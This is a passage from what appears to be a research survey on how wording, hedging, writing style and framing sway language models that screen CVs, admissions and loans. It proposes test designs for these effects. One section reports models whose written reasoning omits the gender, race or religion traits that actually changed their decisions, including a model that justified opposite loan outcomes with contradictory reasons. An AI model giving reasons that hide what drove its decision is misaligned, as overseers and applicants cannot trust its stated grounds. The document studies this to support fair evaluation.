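| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
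| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

Because the equal CVs differed in both wording and demographic signals, we can't attribute a wrong choice to wording alone. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 98% and 99% of equal pairs, respectively, so neither the rewording nor the signals often led them to prefer one candidate. For nurse practitioner CVs, GPT-5 abstained on only 84% of equal pairs.

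A model that abstains when candidates are equally qualified may also abstain when one is better qualified. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96% of equal pairs, but when one candidate had an extra qualification, it chose that candidate no more than half the time. For the median model, 93% of errors on unequal pairs were abstentions and 7% were choices of the weaker candidate.

An option to abstain can also hide small preferences. A model that leans slightly towards the better-written of two equal CVs may still call them equal, but a system that ranks applicants by score would put one first. How often a model abstains also depends on the instructions. When the researchers rephrased the comparison prompt by hand, Gemma 3 12B's abstentions on equal pairs rose from 37% to 89%, while its correct choices on unequal pairs fell from 96% to 69%.

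Where a qualification appears may matter too. When the extra qualification was only in the CV's opening summary, models chose the better candidate 66% of the time on average, compared with 83% when it was in the body. There were only 28 summary-only cases, and nearly all involved soft skills such as curiosity. But models averaged 81% across all soft skills, so the type of skill probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

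The models' own explanations are unreliable evidence of what influenced their decisions. Castleman and colleagues found that models sometimes gave "better formatting" as the reason for choosing between equal candidates when the CVs had similar formatting.

### Confident and hedged answers

In a personal statement or interview, applicants also choose how firmly to state what they know. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models respond to hedging (softening a claim with phrases such as "I think" or "it seems").

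The researchers collected 100 interview questions, mostly for software engineers, and prepared a good answer to each. They then had GPT-4o reword the answers to add hedges, and read the two versions side by side to check that the content matched.

Seven open models, with 1.5 billion to 104 billion parameters, marked simulated interviews. Each interview had ten randomly chosen questions, and the answers were either all confident or all hedged. Each model marked 20 interviews of each kind. For each interview, the model marked every answer from 1 to 5, reviewed its marks and reasons, and then recommended advancing the candidate, advancing with reservations, or not advancing.

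Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged answers 2.61, about 20% lower. The 25.6% reduction reported in the abstract is apparently the gap divided by the hedged average instead of the confident one. All seven models scored hedged answers lower, with gaps from 0.41 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 to 1.30 for Llama 3.3 70B, so larger models were not necessarily fairer.

Candidates who gave hedged answers also more often received a final recommendation of "do not advance" or "advance with reservations", but Kharchenko and colleagues show this only in a chart without numbers. The average scores suggest that the difference could be substantial. The researchers' software used 3.0 as its threshold for advancing a candidate. Every model's average was below 3.0 for hedged answers, and six of the seven averages were above it for confident ones.

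The models' comments also differed. Llama 3.3 70B praised the clarity of the answers in 8 of 11 confident interviews and in none of the 11 hedged ones. It credited five of the confident candidates, and none of those who hedged, with a clear understanding of the technical material.

Some of the published pairs also differ in content, though. When asked about managing several projects, only the confident candidate mentions using task management tools. A marker who rewards concrete detail would have a reason to prefer that answer. The average gap therefore probably reflects some differences in content, but it is hard to tell how much without marks for each pair.

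Kharchenko and colleagues also tested answers without "a" and "the", which speakers of languages without articles often leave out. Four of the seven models scored these answers significantly differently from the standard versions. The researchers report only significance levels for this test, not the size or direction of the difference.

### Whether hedging is style or evidence

A lower mark for hedging would be a framing effect if applicants hedged purely out of habit. But if they hedge more when they know less, hedging gives the reader information, as a referee's choice of "failed" over "passed" can.

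Kharchenko and colleagues argue that hedging is mostly a learned way of speaking, and cite research that differences in hedging persist among speakers who are equally confident and expert. Women hedge slightly more than men in job interviews, so penalizing hedging could also disadvantage women.

But some of their examples change the strength of a claim. They gave the models several pairs of answers as examples that deserve equal marks. In one pair, the direct candidate says they know how to use Python and SQL, while the one who hedges says they are "fairly comfortable" with them. In another, one candidate says they learned about the company's recent expansion, while the other says they believe they "saw something about" it. A human interviewer could reasonably conclude that the second candidate in each pair knows less.

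A hedge can also make an answer more accurate. Big-O notation describes how an algorithm's running time or memory use grows with the size of its input. The benchmark's hedged answer relates it "mainly" to the worst case, and the confident answer omits "mainly". Programmers usually apply the notation to the worst case, but it can describe other cases too, so the hedged answer is better. Similarly, an applicant who writes "I hope to work on batteries" is being accurate about an uncertain future.

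Whether a model should respond to style also depends on the purpose of the assessment. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a screening framework designed for recruitment in Japan, scores whether a CV is concise and avoids mixing spoken, written and honorific styles. An employer that uses this rubric has decided that style counts, so a model that responds to style is following instructions. By contrast, Kharchenko and colleagues' rubric covered clarity, relevance and depth, but not confidence.

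To find out whether a model penalizes hedged wording itself or infers weaker skills from it, a tester could state in both versions of a profile that the applicant scored 82% on a supervised programming test. If the penalty for "I think I can program in Python" disappears, the model was probably treating the hedge as a sign of weaker skills. If the penalty remains, it is harder to defend, because the test result is more reliable evidence of skill than the phrase.

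### Summaries written by the model that judges them

Polished prose may help an applicant most when it resembles the writing of the model judging it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, using 2,245 CVs that people had written before chatbots became common. They removed the opening summary from each CV and had nine language models write a new one from the rest of the CV.

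The researchers then gave each model two summaries of the same candidate, one written by a person and one by the model itself, and asked it to pick the stronger. They left out the rest of the CV, randomised the order of the two summaries and limited the length of the new ones.

Self-preference here means the share of choices that went to the model's own summary minus the share that went to the other one. Eight of the nine models favoured their own writing over the human version, by 26 to 98 percentage points. After adjusting statistically for features such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the CV, the figure was 82 points for GPT-4o, 79 for Llama 3.3 70B and 72 for DeepSeek V3. A figure of 82 points means that GPT-4o chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

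The models may have preferred their own summaries because these were better, or because a summary written from the whole CV could include achievements that the applicant left out. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which each model only improved the wording of the human summary. The preference weakened overall but still exceeded 90 points for some models. They also had 18 people judge some of the original pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summary even when people preferred the human one.

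There is weaker evidence that models favour their own writing over other models' writing. Before any adjustment, DeepSeek V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 28 points, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek V3's summaries over its own by 39 points. When Xu and colleagues used human judgements to adjust for quality, none of the preferences between models was statistically significant. Much of what they call self-preference may therefore be a preference for the kind of prose that language models write.

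To estimate the practical effect, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two versions of each of five candidates, one written by a human and one by a model, and the judge picked four of the ten. Candidates who had used the same model as the judge were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Real pools don't contain two versions of each candidate, and differences in qualifications would reduce the influence of style.

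More information about a candidate can change which AI model's writing an evaluator favours. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) estimated how strongly a panel of nine models favoured each model's writing style, on a scale where zero means no preference. GPT-4o mini's cover letters scored 2.98 when the panel saw only the letter and 0.05 when it also saw the CV. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash became the favourite, with a score of 2.44.

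### Personal stories and explicit rules

In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), Chun and Elkins found that adding emotional stories had almost no effect on decisions governed by explicit rules. The same researchers compared "should" with "should not" in moral dilemmas.

Their main experiment had nine cases, three each from grade appeals, loans and emergency medicine. In one loan case, the rules required a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant had 672, so the correct decision was to deny the loan. Each case had three kinds of prompt:

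1. The emotional version added a story, such as an account of insecure housing and personal danger.
2. The neutral version added a passage on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden. Its length was within 10% of the story's, so that a longer prompt couldn't explain a difference.
3. The evidence version changed a fact that mattered under the rules. The credit score rose to 700, for example, so the decision should change to approval. This was a positive control, meaning a change that ought to affect the decision.

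The experiment covered eight models: GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 32B. The stories came in three strengths and two writing styles, and each prompt was run 20 times.

The approval rate was 0.1 percentage points lower with the emotional story than with the neutral passage (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4). The interval lies within the researchers' margin of 3 points either way. Only 2.9% of matched decisions changed, about equally in each direction.

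Chun and Elkins also express the difference as Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

They obtained an *h* of 0.003 and cite values of 0.3 to 0.8 from studies of people. An *h* of 0.3 corresponds to a success rate rising from 34% to about 49%. GPT-4's shift between the admit and reject questions in BiasBuster works out at about 0.85. But the human values come from different tasks, so they do not show how people would have decided these nine cases.

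In the positive controls, models responded correctly to new evidence at least 97% of the time for loans and medicine, but only 44% and 55% of the time in two of the three grade appeals. Of the three areas, grade appeals are the closest to admissions. If a model often fails to respond when the evidence changes, its failure to respond to a story is a weaker sign that it resists the effects of wording.

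The original prompts told the models to ignore personal stories. When Chun and Elkins removed that instruction, the difference was +1.0 point. When they removed the rules against considering stories and also placed the story among the facts of the case, it was +2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. That interval doesn't rule out an effect larger than their 3-point margin, although they call the result negligible. Even this version kept the credit thresholds and other decision rules.

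They also tested three cases without a clear answer. In one, the question was whether a student had made "substantial progress", and the story raised approvals by 8.2 points (interval −1.5 to +17.9). That range includes no effect, but also effects large enough to matter in admissions. Across five immigration cases, the average shift was small but detectable, at +0.8 points. Llama 3 8B's shift was much larger, at +6.1.

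### Why the results disagree

Differences between the models can't explain all of the disagreement. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest penalty for hedging, 1.30 points out of 5, but emotional stories changed its approvals by only 0.8 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Mistral 7B changed its answer in 41.4% of comparisons between rewritten CVs, but stories lowered its approvals by only 2.6 percentage points. That small effect is uncertain, because Mistral failed to give usable answers more often in the neutral version than in the emotional one.

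Explicit rules are a more plausible explanation. A rule specifies which facts matter and how much, whereas a rubric with a criterion like "depth" leaves room for style to influence the mark. Chun and Elkins's tests don't settle the question, because they removed only the rules about stories and kept the thresholds.

Rules also make cases clear-cut, which alone could hide an effect. Suppose an unfavourable phrase lowers the lead of "admit" over "reject" in the model's internal scores by 1. At a temperature of 1, this would reduce the chance of admission from 62% to 38% for an applicant with a lead of 0.5, but only from 99.8% to 99.3% for one with a lead of 6.

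The form of the answer may also contribute. Chen and Xiao compared scores, and Kharchenko and colleagues recorded marks. Chun and Elkins recorded only decisions to approve or deny, or the equivalent in medicine, which are less sensitive to small changes than scores or marks.

The experiments also differed in what they changed. Adding a hedge alters the statement the model has to judge, and polishing a CV rewrites the evidence for each skill. Chun and Elkins added an emotional story but kept the decisive fact, a credit score of 672, the same in both versions. They didn't vary how the score was described, for example as "only 8 points short" in one version and "below the minimum" in the other. Their result is good evidence that models can disregard irrelevant emotional material when applying a clear rule, but it doesn't show whether models would disregard the wording of the relevant facts.

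### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could vary the rules and the type of wording independently, using the same applicants and models. Some prompts would give the model an explicit rule: admit anyone who passed at least 18 of 20 courses and reject everyone else. Others would give it an open instruction: admit applicants who show promise for research.

Each applicant would appear in two matched pairs under each instruction. One pair would state the same relevant facts in different words, such as "passed 18 of 20" and "failed 2 of 20". The other would keep the wording of those facts fixed and add an emotional story to one version and a neutral passage of the same length to the other. The story should contain nothing relevant to academic promise, because otherwise the open instruction would give the model a legitimate reason to consider it.

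Half of the applicants should be clearly strong or clearly weak, and the other half should be close to the cutoff under the open instruction. A pilot could find the borderline applicants by running neutral profiles repeatedly and choosing those the model admits between 30% and 70% of the time. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Explicit rules prevent the effect | Both types of wording change decisions under the open instruction, but neither does under the rule |
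| The type of wording matters | Rewording the facts changes decisions under both instructions, while stories have little effect under either |
| Clear-cut cases hide the effect | Under the open instruction, decisions change for borderline applicants but not for clearly strong or weak ones |
| The models differ | The same wording and instruction change some models' decisions but not others' |

One possible explanation is that wording affects only borderline applicants, and a rule may help by leaving fewer cases in doubt. A tester can check this by also collecting scores from 0 to 100 in separate runs. If wording changes the scores of clearly strong applicants under the open instruction but not under the rule, the rule does more than reduce the number of doubtful cases.

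The experiment needs eight prompts per applicant, because there are two instructions, two types of wording and two versions of each. With 200 applicants and ten runs of each prompt, that makes 16,000 decisions per model, not counting the scores, paraphrase controls and positive controls. The models should include Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B, which link the existing studies, along with the model the institution intends to use.

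## Comparing decisions between models

Two models can admit the same share of applicants but choose different people. Neither the share admitted nor the choice of people shows how easily a phrase would change the models' decisions. A comparison of models therefore has to measure separately how many applicants each one admits, which facts affect its decisions, and how much wording changes them.

### Why one number is not enough

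The chance of admission depends on *d*, the lead of "admit" over "reject" in the model's internal scores. A simple equation splits that lead into parts:

d = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + f·s

The *x*s are facts about the applicant, such as grades, and the *w*s are the weights the model gives them. The constant *b* is the model's general leniency. *s* is +1 if the wording is favourable and −1 if it is unfavourable, and *f* is the strength of the wording's effect.

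Suppose *f* is 0.4 in two models, so that changing the wording moves the lead by 0.8 in both. In the lenient model, an applicant whose lead would otherwise be 0 has a 60% chance of admission under favourable wording and 40% under unfavourable wording. In the strict model, the same applicant's lead would otherwise be −3, and the chances are 6.9% and 3.2%. The admission rate differs by 20 points in the lenient model and by less than 4 in the strict one. The strict model looks more resistant to wording only because it rejects nearly everyone, since wording has the same effect on the lead in both models.

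The odds ratio avoids this problem. Odds are the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection, and in this example favourable wording multiplies them by about 2.2 in both models. But odds ratios become unreliable when a model admits very few people. If the models give scores, the tester can instead set each model's cutoff so that they all admit the same share of neutral profiles. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both happened to admit roughly half of the BiasBuster students, which makes their very different reactions to the admit and reject questions easier to compare.

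Models with the same admission rate can also have opposite preferences. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor whom other researchers ask for a paper, a dataset or a CV. In a pilot, the models saw one request at a time and approved them all. When they had to choose between two requesters, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured those from the Global South, while two small open models, Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B, favoured those from the Global North.

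A difference between two models also needs its own confidence interval. Suppose wording changes model A's admission rate by 10 points, with an interval from 4 to 16, and model B's by 5 points, with an interval from −1 to 11. Only A's effect is significant, but that doesn't show that A is more sensitive to wording than B. The difference between the two effects is 5 points, and if the estimates are independent, its interval runs from about −3.5 to 13.5, which includes zero. Giving both models the same applicants, and resampling each applicant's answers from both models together, usually narrows this interval.

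### Four open models and 30,000 college applicants

In a September 2025 experiment, Nghiem and colleagues measured leniency and weights in detail. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Mistral v0.3, Qwen 2 and Llama 3.1.

The researchers generated 30,000 applicant profiles from statistics published by the Common App, an American application service, and the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test. They drew a family income for each applicant, then made the other attributes depend on it to a realistic degree. Income correlated at about 0.4 with SAT scores and about 0.15 with school grades. Richer applicants also tended to have more activities, leadership roles and awards. Four attributes were indirect signs of family background: home ZIP code, attendance at a public or private school, eligibility for an application fee waiver, and being in the first generation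 of the family to attend college. The profiles had no essays or reference letters.

Each model judged applicants for 60 real colleges, 20 in each of three bands: highly selective (acceptance rates below 15%), selective (15% to 30%) and moderately selective (30% to 50%). Every college received 10,000 profiles. One version of the prompt gave only the college's band and the other gave its exact acceptance rate, so each model made 1.2 million one-word decisions.

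The models differed widely in leniency. At highly selective colleges, Gemma and Qwen admitted fewer than 15% of applicants, roughly matching the colleges' own rates. Mistral admitted more than 40%, even when the prompt stated the college's exact acceptance rate, and Llama rejected almost everyone. Stating the rate more than halved Gemma's admissions at moderately selective colleges, but it made Qwen slightly more lenient at the less selective ones. An instruction that corrects one model's leniency may therefore have little effect on another model or make it more lenient.

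The researchers used a regression to separate the effect of each attribute on the models' decisions from the effects of the others. It compares applicants in the same fifth of an academic ranking, which combines grades, SAT scores and activities, with grades and scores counting most. The first three columns of figures in the table are odds ratios from prompts that gave only the selectivity band. The last two columns show the logarithm of each background odds ratio divided by the logarithm of the academic one, so a value of 2 means that the attribute helped as much as moving up two fifths in the academic ranking.

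| Model and answer | First generation | Fee waiver | One academic fifth higher | First generation, in academic fifths | Fee waiver, in academic fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, decision only | 1.89 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemma, explained | 1.38 | 3.67 | 2.74 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Mistral, decision only | 5.75 | 2.04 | 2.94 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Mistral, explained | 3.54 | 1.70 | 1.58 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
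| Qwen, decision only | 10.30 | 1.86 | 2.45 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen, explained | 7.22 | 2.10 | 2.08 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama, explained | 3.38 | 2.10 | 1.69 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

All the models favoured applicants with signs of hardship, but by very different amounts. For an applicant with a 10% chance of admission, being a first-generation student would raise that chance to 53% in Qwen but only 17% in Gemma. Yet the two models had similar admission rates at highly selective colleges, both below 15%.

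The prompt changed how much weight the models gave to applicants' characteristics, as well as how readily they admitted applicants. When the prompt stated the exact acceptance rate, Gemma's odds ratio for a fee waiver rose from 2.25 to 4.15, while Qwen's for first-generation status fell from 10.30 to 6.96. With that prompt, among applicants in the top academic fifth at highly selective colleges, Gemma admitted 27% of the most disadvantaged, more than four times its rate for the most advantaged.

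The models responded mainly to explicit labels. Moving up one fifth in ZIP code income raised an applicant's odds of admission by only 3% to 8%, and applicants from public schools did slightly worse than those from private ones. Two equally poor applicants could therefore fare very differently if only one had ticked the box for a fee waiver.

### What asking for an explanation changed

Nghiem and colleagues repeated a tenth of the decisions with a prompt that also required a justification of up to five sentences. With the new prompt, Llama no longer rejected nearly every applicant. Admission rates fell by 3.4 to 8.7 points for Gemma and Mistral and rose slightly for Qwen.

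The paper's abstract reports that explanations amplified the preference for poorer applicants, while its results section reports that they generally weakened it. Most of the odds ratios for first-generation status and fee waivers did fall. But academic performance also lost influence in two of the three models that allow a comparison, and in Mistral it lost more than the background attributes did. Measured in fifths of academic performance, a fee waiver counted for more in all three models with explanations, while first-generation status counted for much more in Mistral, about the same in Qwen and half as much in Gemma.

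Measuring in academic fifths makes the comparison fairer here because it uses the ratio between two weights. If writing an explanation merely made the answers more erratic, that ratio would stay roughly the same, but every odds ratio would shrink towards 1, making it look as if every factor had less influence on the model's decisions.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label 60,000 of the explanations. About 67% cited first-generation status and 44% the fee waiver, but only 11% cited the type of school and 5% the ZIP code, in line with the weights from the regression. Lack of hardship often counted against an applicant. When someone was not a first-generation student, about 46% of the explanations treated this as a weakness. Nghiem and colleagues point out that under guidelines for holistic review, admissions officers are meant to consider hardship, not to mark down strong applicants who lack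 it.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of wording, because all three versions of its question were neutral. In the decision-only prompts that named just the selectivity band, the standard deviation between versions was at most 0.12 in the log-odds of admission, enough to move a 50% chance to 53%. The order of the attributes mattered a little more, with a standard deviation of up to 0.22. These are average shifts, so individual decisions could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

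### Traits that the written reasoning leaves out

The explanations in that experiment roughly matched the weights, but sometimes a model's reasoning omits what changed its decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automatic search for such omissions. One of their three tasks used 1,500 synthetic university applications with academic records and personal statements. The search works as follows:

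1. Software sorts the applications into ten clusters, and a language model reads three from each cluster and proposes traits that might influence a decision.
2. A language model writes two versions of an application for each trait. One version adds the trait or makes it prominent, and the other removes it. Another model discards traits whose two versions also differ in other ways.
3. The model under test reasons in writing about each version and then admits or rejects the applicant.
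4. The search applies McNemar's test to the changed decisions, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of traits.
5. Another model reads the reasoning wherever the decision changed. If more than 30% of these cases cite the trait as a reason, the search drops it, because the model has been open about it.

Only traits related to gender and race passed all five steps in the admissions task. The table gives the differences in admission rates in percentage points. In every case, the rate was higher for women or minority applicants.

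| Model | Women over men | Minority-sounding over White-sounding names | Minority race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | – | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.6–2.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 6.0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 4.6 | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | – | – |

A trait marked with a dash may still have affected the model's decisions. The model may have cited it openly, the effect may have been too small to reach significance, or the search may never have proposed that trait for that model. Grok 4.1 Fast has no entries mainly because it discusses demographics so freely. Its reasoning cited 87% of the proposed traits before the researchers changed anything, and in admissions it sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour. Counting only hidden influences would rank Grok as the best of the seven, although its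 decisions may depend on race and gender as much as the other models' do.

A trait can affect a model's decision without appearing in its reasoning. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one of two applications with identical finances and approved the other, where the only difference was an added sentence about the applicant's religion in one of them. It described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when rejecting one application, but reasoned that good credit outweighed the same debt-to-income ratio when approving the other. Across all loan decisions that changed with religion, religion was cited in the reasoning for only 12.4%.

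These effects are small and somewhat uncertain. Across the three tasks, about a third of the reported differences have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The language model that checked the reasoning matched human annotators' judgments 84% of the time. Its errors were mostly marking a trait as cited when it wasn't, so some hidden influences probably went unreported. The rewriting step is another weak point, since the quality check rejected 42% of the proposed traits and may have missed other faulty ones.

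The search can also find sensitivity to style. In the loan task, a formal tone raised approvals by 3.3 points in Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 points in the 27B version, and the reasoning from both models usually didn't mention it. The admissions results include no style traits. The software accepts traits that people propose, so a person could use the same search to test favourable and unfavourable wording by supplying the two versions.

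### Larger and newer models

The newest models in these two admissions experiments date from 2025, and neither experiment compared favourable with unfavourable wording. Several 2026 studies, described below, made this comparison, some with much newer models. They used tasks other than admissions, so their results are only a guide to what might happen with applicants.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues asked seven models for advice in 240 situations involving health, money, education and careers, or legal rights. Each situation offered an uncertain benefit. One version of the prompt gave the chance of success, such as 60%, and another gave the chance of not succeeding, 40%. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain.

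The recommendation changed in 32.4% of 6,644 matched groups. Nearly all of these changes (98.1%) were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.6% of groups switched between "yes" and "no". In the most common change, the recommendation was "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success and "no" when it gave the chance of failure. The next most common was from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these two account for 92% of all changes, so when the wording changed the recommendation, giving the chance of failure usually made it less favorable.

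Randomness explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, runs disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons when the wording was the same and in 34.3% when it differed.

An admissions office that allows only "admit" and "reject" couldn't observe most of these changes directly, and the study doesn't show how the models would have decided their uncertain cases. The result applies more naturally to a system with a waiting list or a category for human review, where an unfavourable phrase might prevent an applicant from getting a second look.

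Newer models were not always more consistent. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63% of groups. But GPT-5 did so in 33%, slightly more than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini at 29%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each did so in about 23% of groups, and Qwen3-VL-235B in 22%.

The ranking of models also depends on how much information they have. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, the November 2026 test with information cards, the models nearly always opened as many cards as the limit allowed before choosing between the safe option and the gamble. The table shows how many percentage points safe choices fell when the wording changed from gains to losses.

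| Model | No cards | Two cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |

Without cards, GPT-4.1 was more than twice as sensitive to wording as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but with four cards it had the smallest gap of any model. Someone who tests models on one-line profiles might therefore choose a different model from someone who tests them on full applications. However, most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, so the cards may have pushed models towards the safe option under both wordings without making them less sensitive to wording.

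Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to wording in these results. GPT-4o-mini was more sensitive than GPT-4o at every card limit, but Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters, had one of the largest gaps when it had no cards. The small open models that screened rewritten CVs showed no simple trend with size either.

### Judges from 2024 and 2026

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven language models as judges, including some of the most recent. They gave the models pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer known to be better. They changed something about the presentation and counted how many verdicts changed beyond the repeat-run baseline. The table gives this number per 100 verdicts.

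| Judge | Answers swap places | Emotional tone | Padding on the better answer | Invented citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 21 | 30 | 4 | 14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 38 | 19 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 29 | 14 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 31 | 13 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 35 | 10 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 35 | 17 | 26 |

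The order of the answers strongly affected the two older models but hardly affected the five newer ones. This improvement may not hold for every recent model or for decisions about applicants, since Roy and colleagues found large order effects when DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra compared CVs. On the other three tests, the newer models changed their verdicts about as often as GPT-4o or more often.

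Some of these changes are reasonable. The newer judges tended to turn against an answer with an invented citation, and a made-up source is a good reason to distrust an answer. The emotional versions are also imperfect tests of tone. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and one angry version of an arithmetic solution opens with a question about having to spell everything out. In each of these pairs, the better answer was better mainly because it was clearer and more coherent, so a rewrite that made it less clear removed part of its real advantage. Without rewrites that keep clarity constant, we can't tell how many of the 29 to 38 changed verdicts came from tone alone.

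Even so, the figures are a reason for caution about having a current model compare personal statements, which vary widely in tone. Chun and Elkins's study of emotional stories found almost no effect, but its cases had explicit decision rules. The judges here had only general criteria such as helpfulness and depth.

In the tone test, the particular prompt accounted for about 90% of the variation in whether a verdict changed. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict, and others changed almost none. If a tester gives two models different sets of matched pairs, the tester could easily mistake a difference between the sets for a difference between the models.

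A cheaper version of a model can also behave differently from the original. Lukassen and colleagues tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The median 2026 language model cost 37 times as much per judgement. Two of the decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are based on Qwen3.8-27B. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen changed 6 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, while the two decision models changed 26 and 27 more. An office that tests one model and then switches to a cheaper model based on it has to repeat the test.

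### Whether reasoning removes the effect

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) makes the strongest claim for reasoning. In the study, 20 models chose between pairs of gambles, and they fell into two groups. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly sensitive to whether the amounts were gains or losses, more so than the 360 people who made the same choices. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were not highly sensitive to this difference.

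Comparisons of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference between conversational and reasoning models. The general version of Qwen 2.5 7B behaved like the conversational models, while the mathematical version of the same size behaved like the reasoning models. Versions of Qwen3 30B and Olmo 3 7B differed in the same way. Larger models generally came closer to choosing the gamble with the highest average payoff, but training could matter more than size.

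However, the researchers' measure of consistency suggests that they changed more than the wording. If *p* is how often a model picks a particular gamble, they calculate

Consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

A model scores perfectly if it always picks a gamble when the amounts are gains and never picks it when they are losses. This scoring makes sense if winning $100 has become losing $100, because the better gamble is then the worse one. It would make no sense if the two versions described the same outcome, because a consistent model should then pick the same gamble both times. The experiment therefore appears to test whether models apply the same logic to gains and losses, rather than whether they ignore a change of wording. It also used only three basic pairs of gambles.

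This helps to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro's results differ so much in the advice study, where Zhang and colleagues changed the wording but not the odds. Gemini changed its recommendation in 32.6% of groups in that study, close to the average for all seven models. In the conversational follow-up, which covered only 32 situations, it did so in 14.1%, the lowest rate of the three models tested. GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, was no steadier than average.

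The tasks also differ in whether they have an answer that can be calculated, which probably matters. A model can work out the average payoff of a gamble with stated odds, and the result is the same however the prompt describes the gamble. Whether to accept a job offer with a 60% chance of working out depends on preferences, which a formula can't provide. Most admissions decisions are more like the job offer, unless the institution has a fixed rule such as a minimum number of passes.

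Longer reasoning also had mixed results in Huang's tests of moral dilemmas, which calculation cannot settle. An institution would have to test its own model with reasoning switched on and off, using the same matched pairs each time. Some pairs should state the same result in ways that arithmetic can reconcile, such as "passed 18 of 20" and "failed 2 of 20". Others should differ in tone, such as a plain and a polished account of the same project. If reasoning helps mainly by calculation, it should make the decisions on the examination results match and have much less effect on those about the project.

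## Whether wording changes the gap between groups

A change of wording can lower one group's chances more than another's, so a model may pass a bias test that uses one wording and still treat the same groups unequally under a different wording.

### Equal under one question, unequal under the other

Suppose a model judges women and men with identical records. It answers "Should we admit this applicant?" and, in a separate conversation, "Should we reject this applicant?"

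| | Admitted, positive question | Admitted, negative question | Admission rate difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Men | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Gap (women minus men) | 0 points | −15 points | 15 points |

An auditor who asked only the first question would find no gap. If the institution later used the second question in its prompt, women would be 15 percentage points less likely to get a place than men with the same records.

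Subtracting the gap under the negative question from the gap under the positive question gives the 15 points in the bottom right corner. Subtracting the men's difference in admission rate between the two questions from the women's gives the same number. Asking whether wording changes the gap between groups is therefore the same as asking whether it affects one group more than the other.

A large framing effect may not change the gap between men and women. If the negative question had also lowered the men's rate to 45%, there would be no gap under either question. The gap can also change when the overall admission rate does not. If the negative question lowered the women's rate by 15 points and raised the men's by 15, the overall rate for an evenly split pool would stay the same, but the gap would change by 30 points.

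A change in a gap is harder to measure than a gap, because it combines four admission rates instead of two. If each of the four cells in the table came from 200 different applicants with a roughly 50% chance of admission, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±10 points for the gap under one question and ±14 points for the change in the gap. Narrowing the second interval to ±5 points would take about 1,500 applicants per cell. Using each profile in all four cells, with only the question and the stated gender changed, usually reduces the number needed.

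### Framing disparity and the discrimination score

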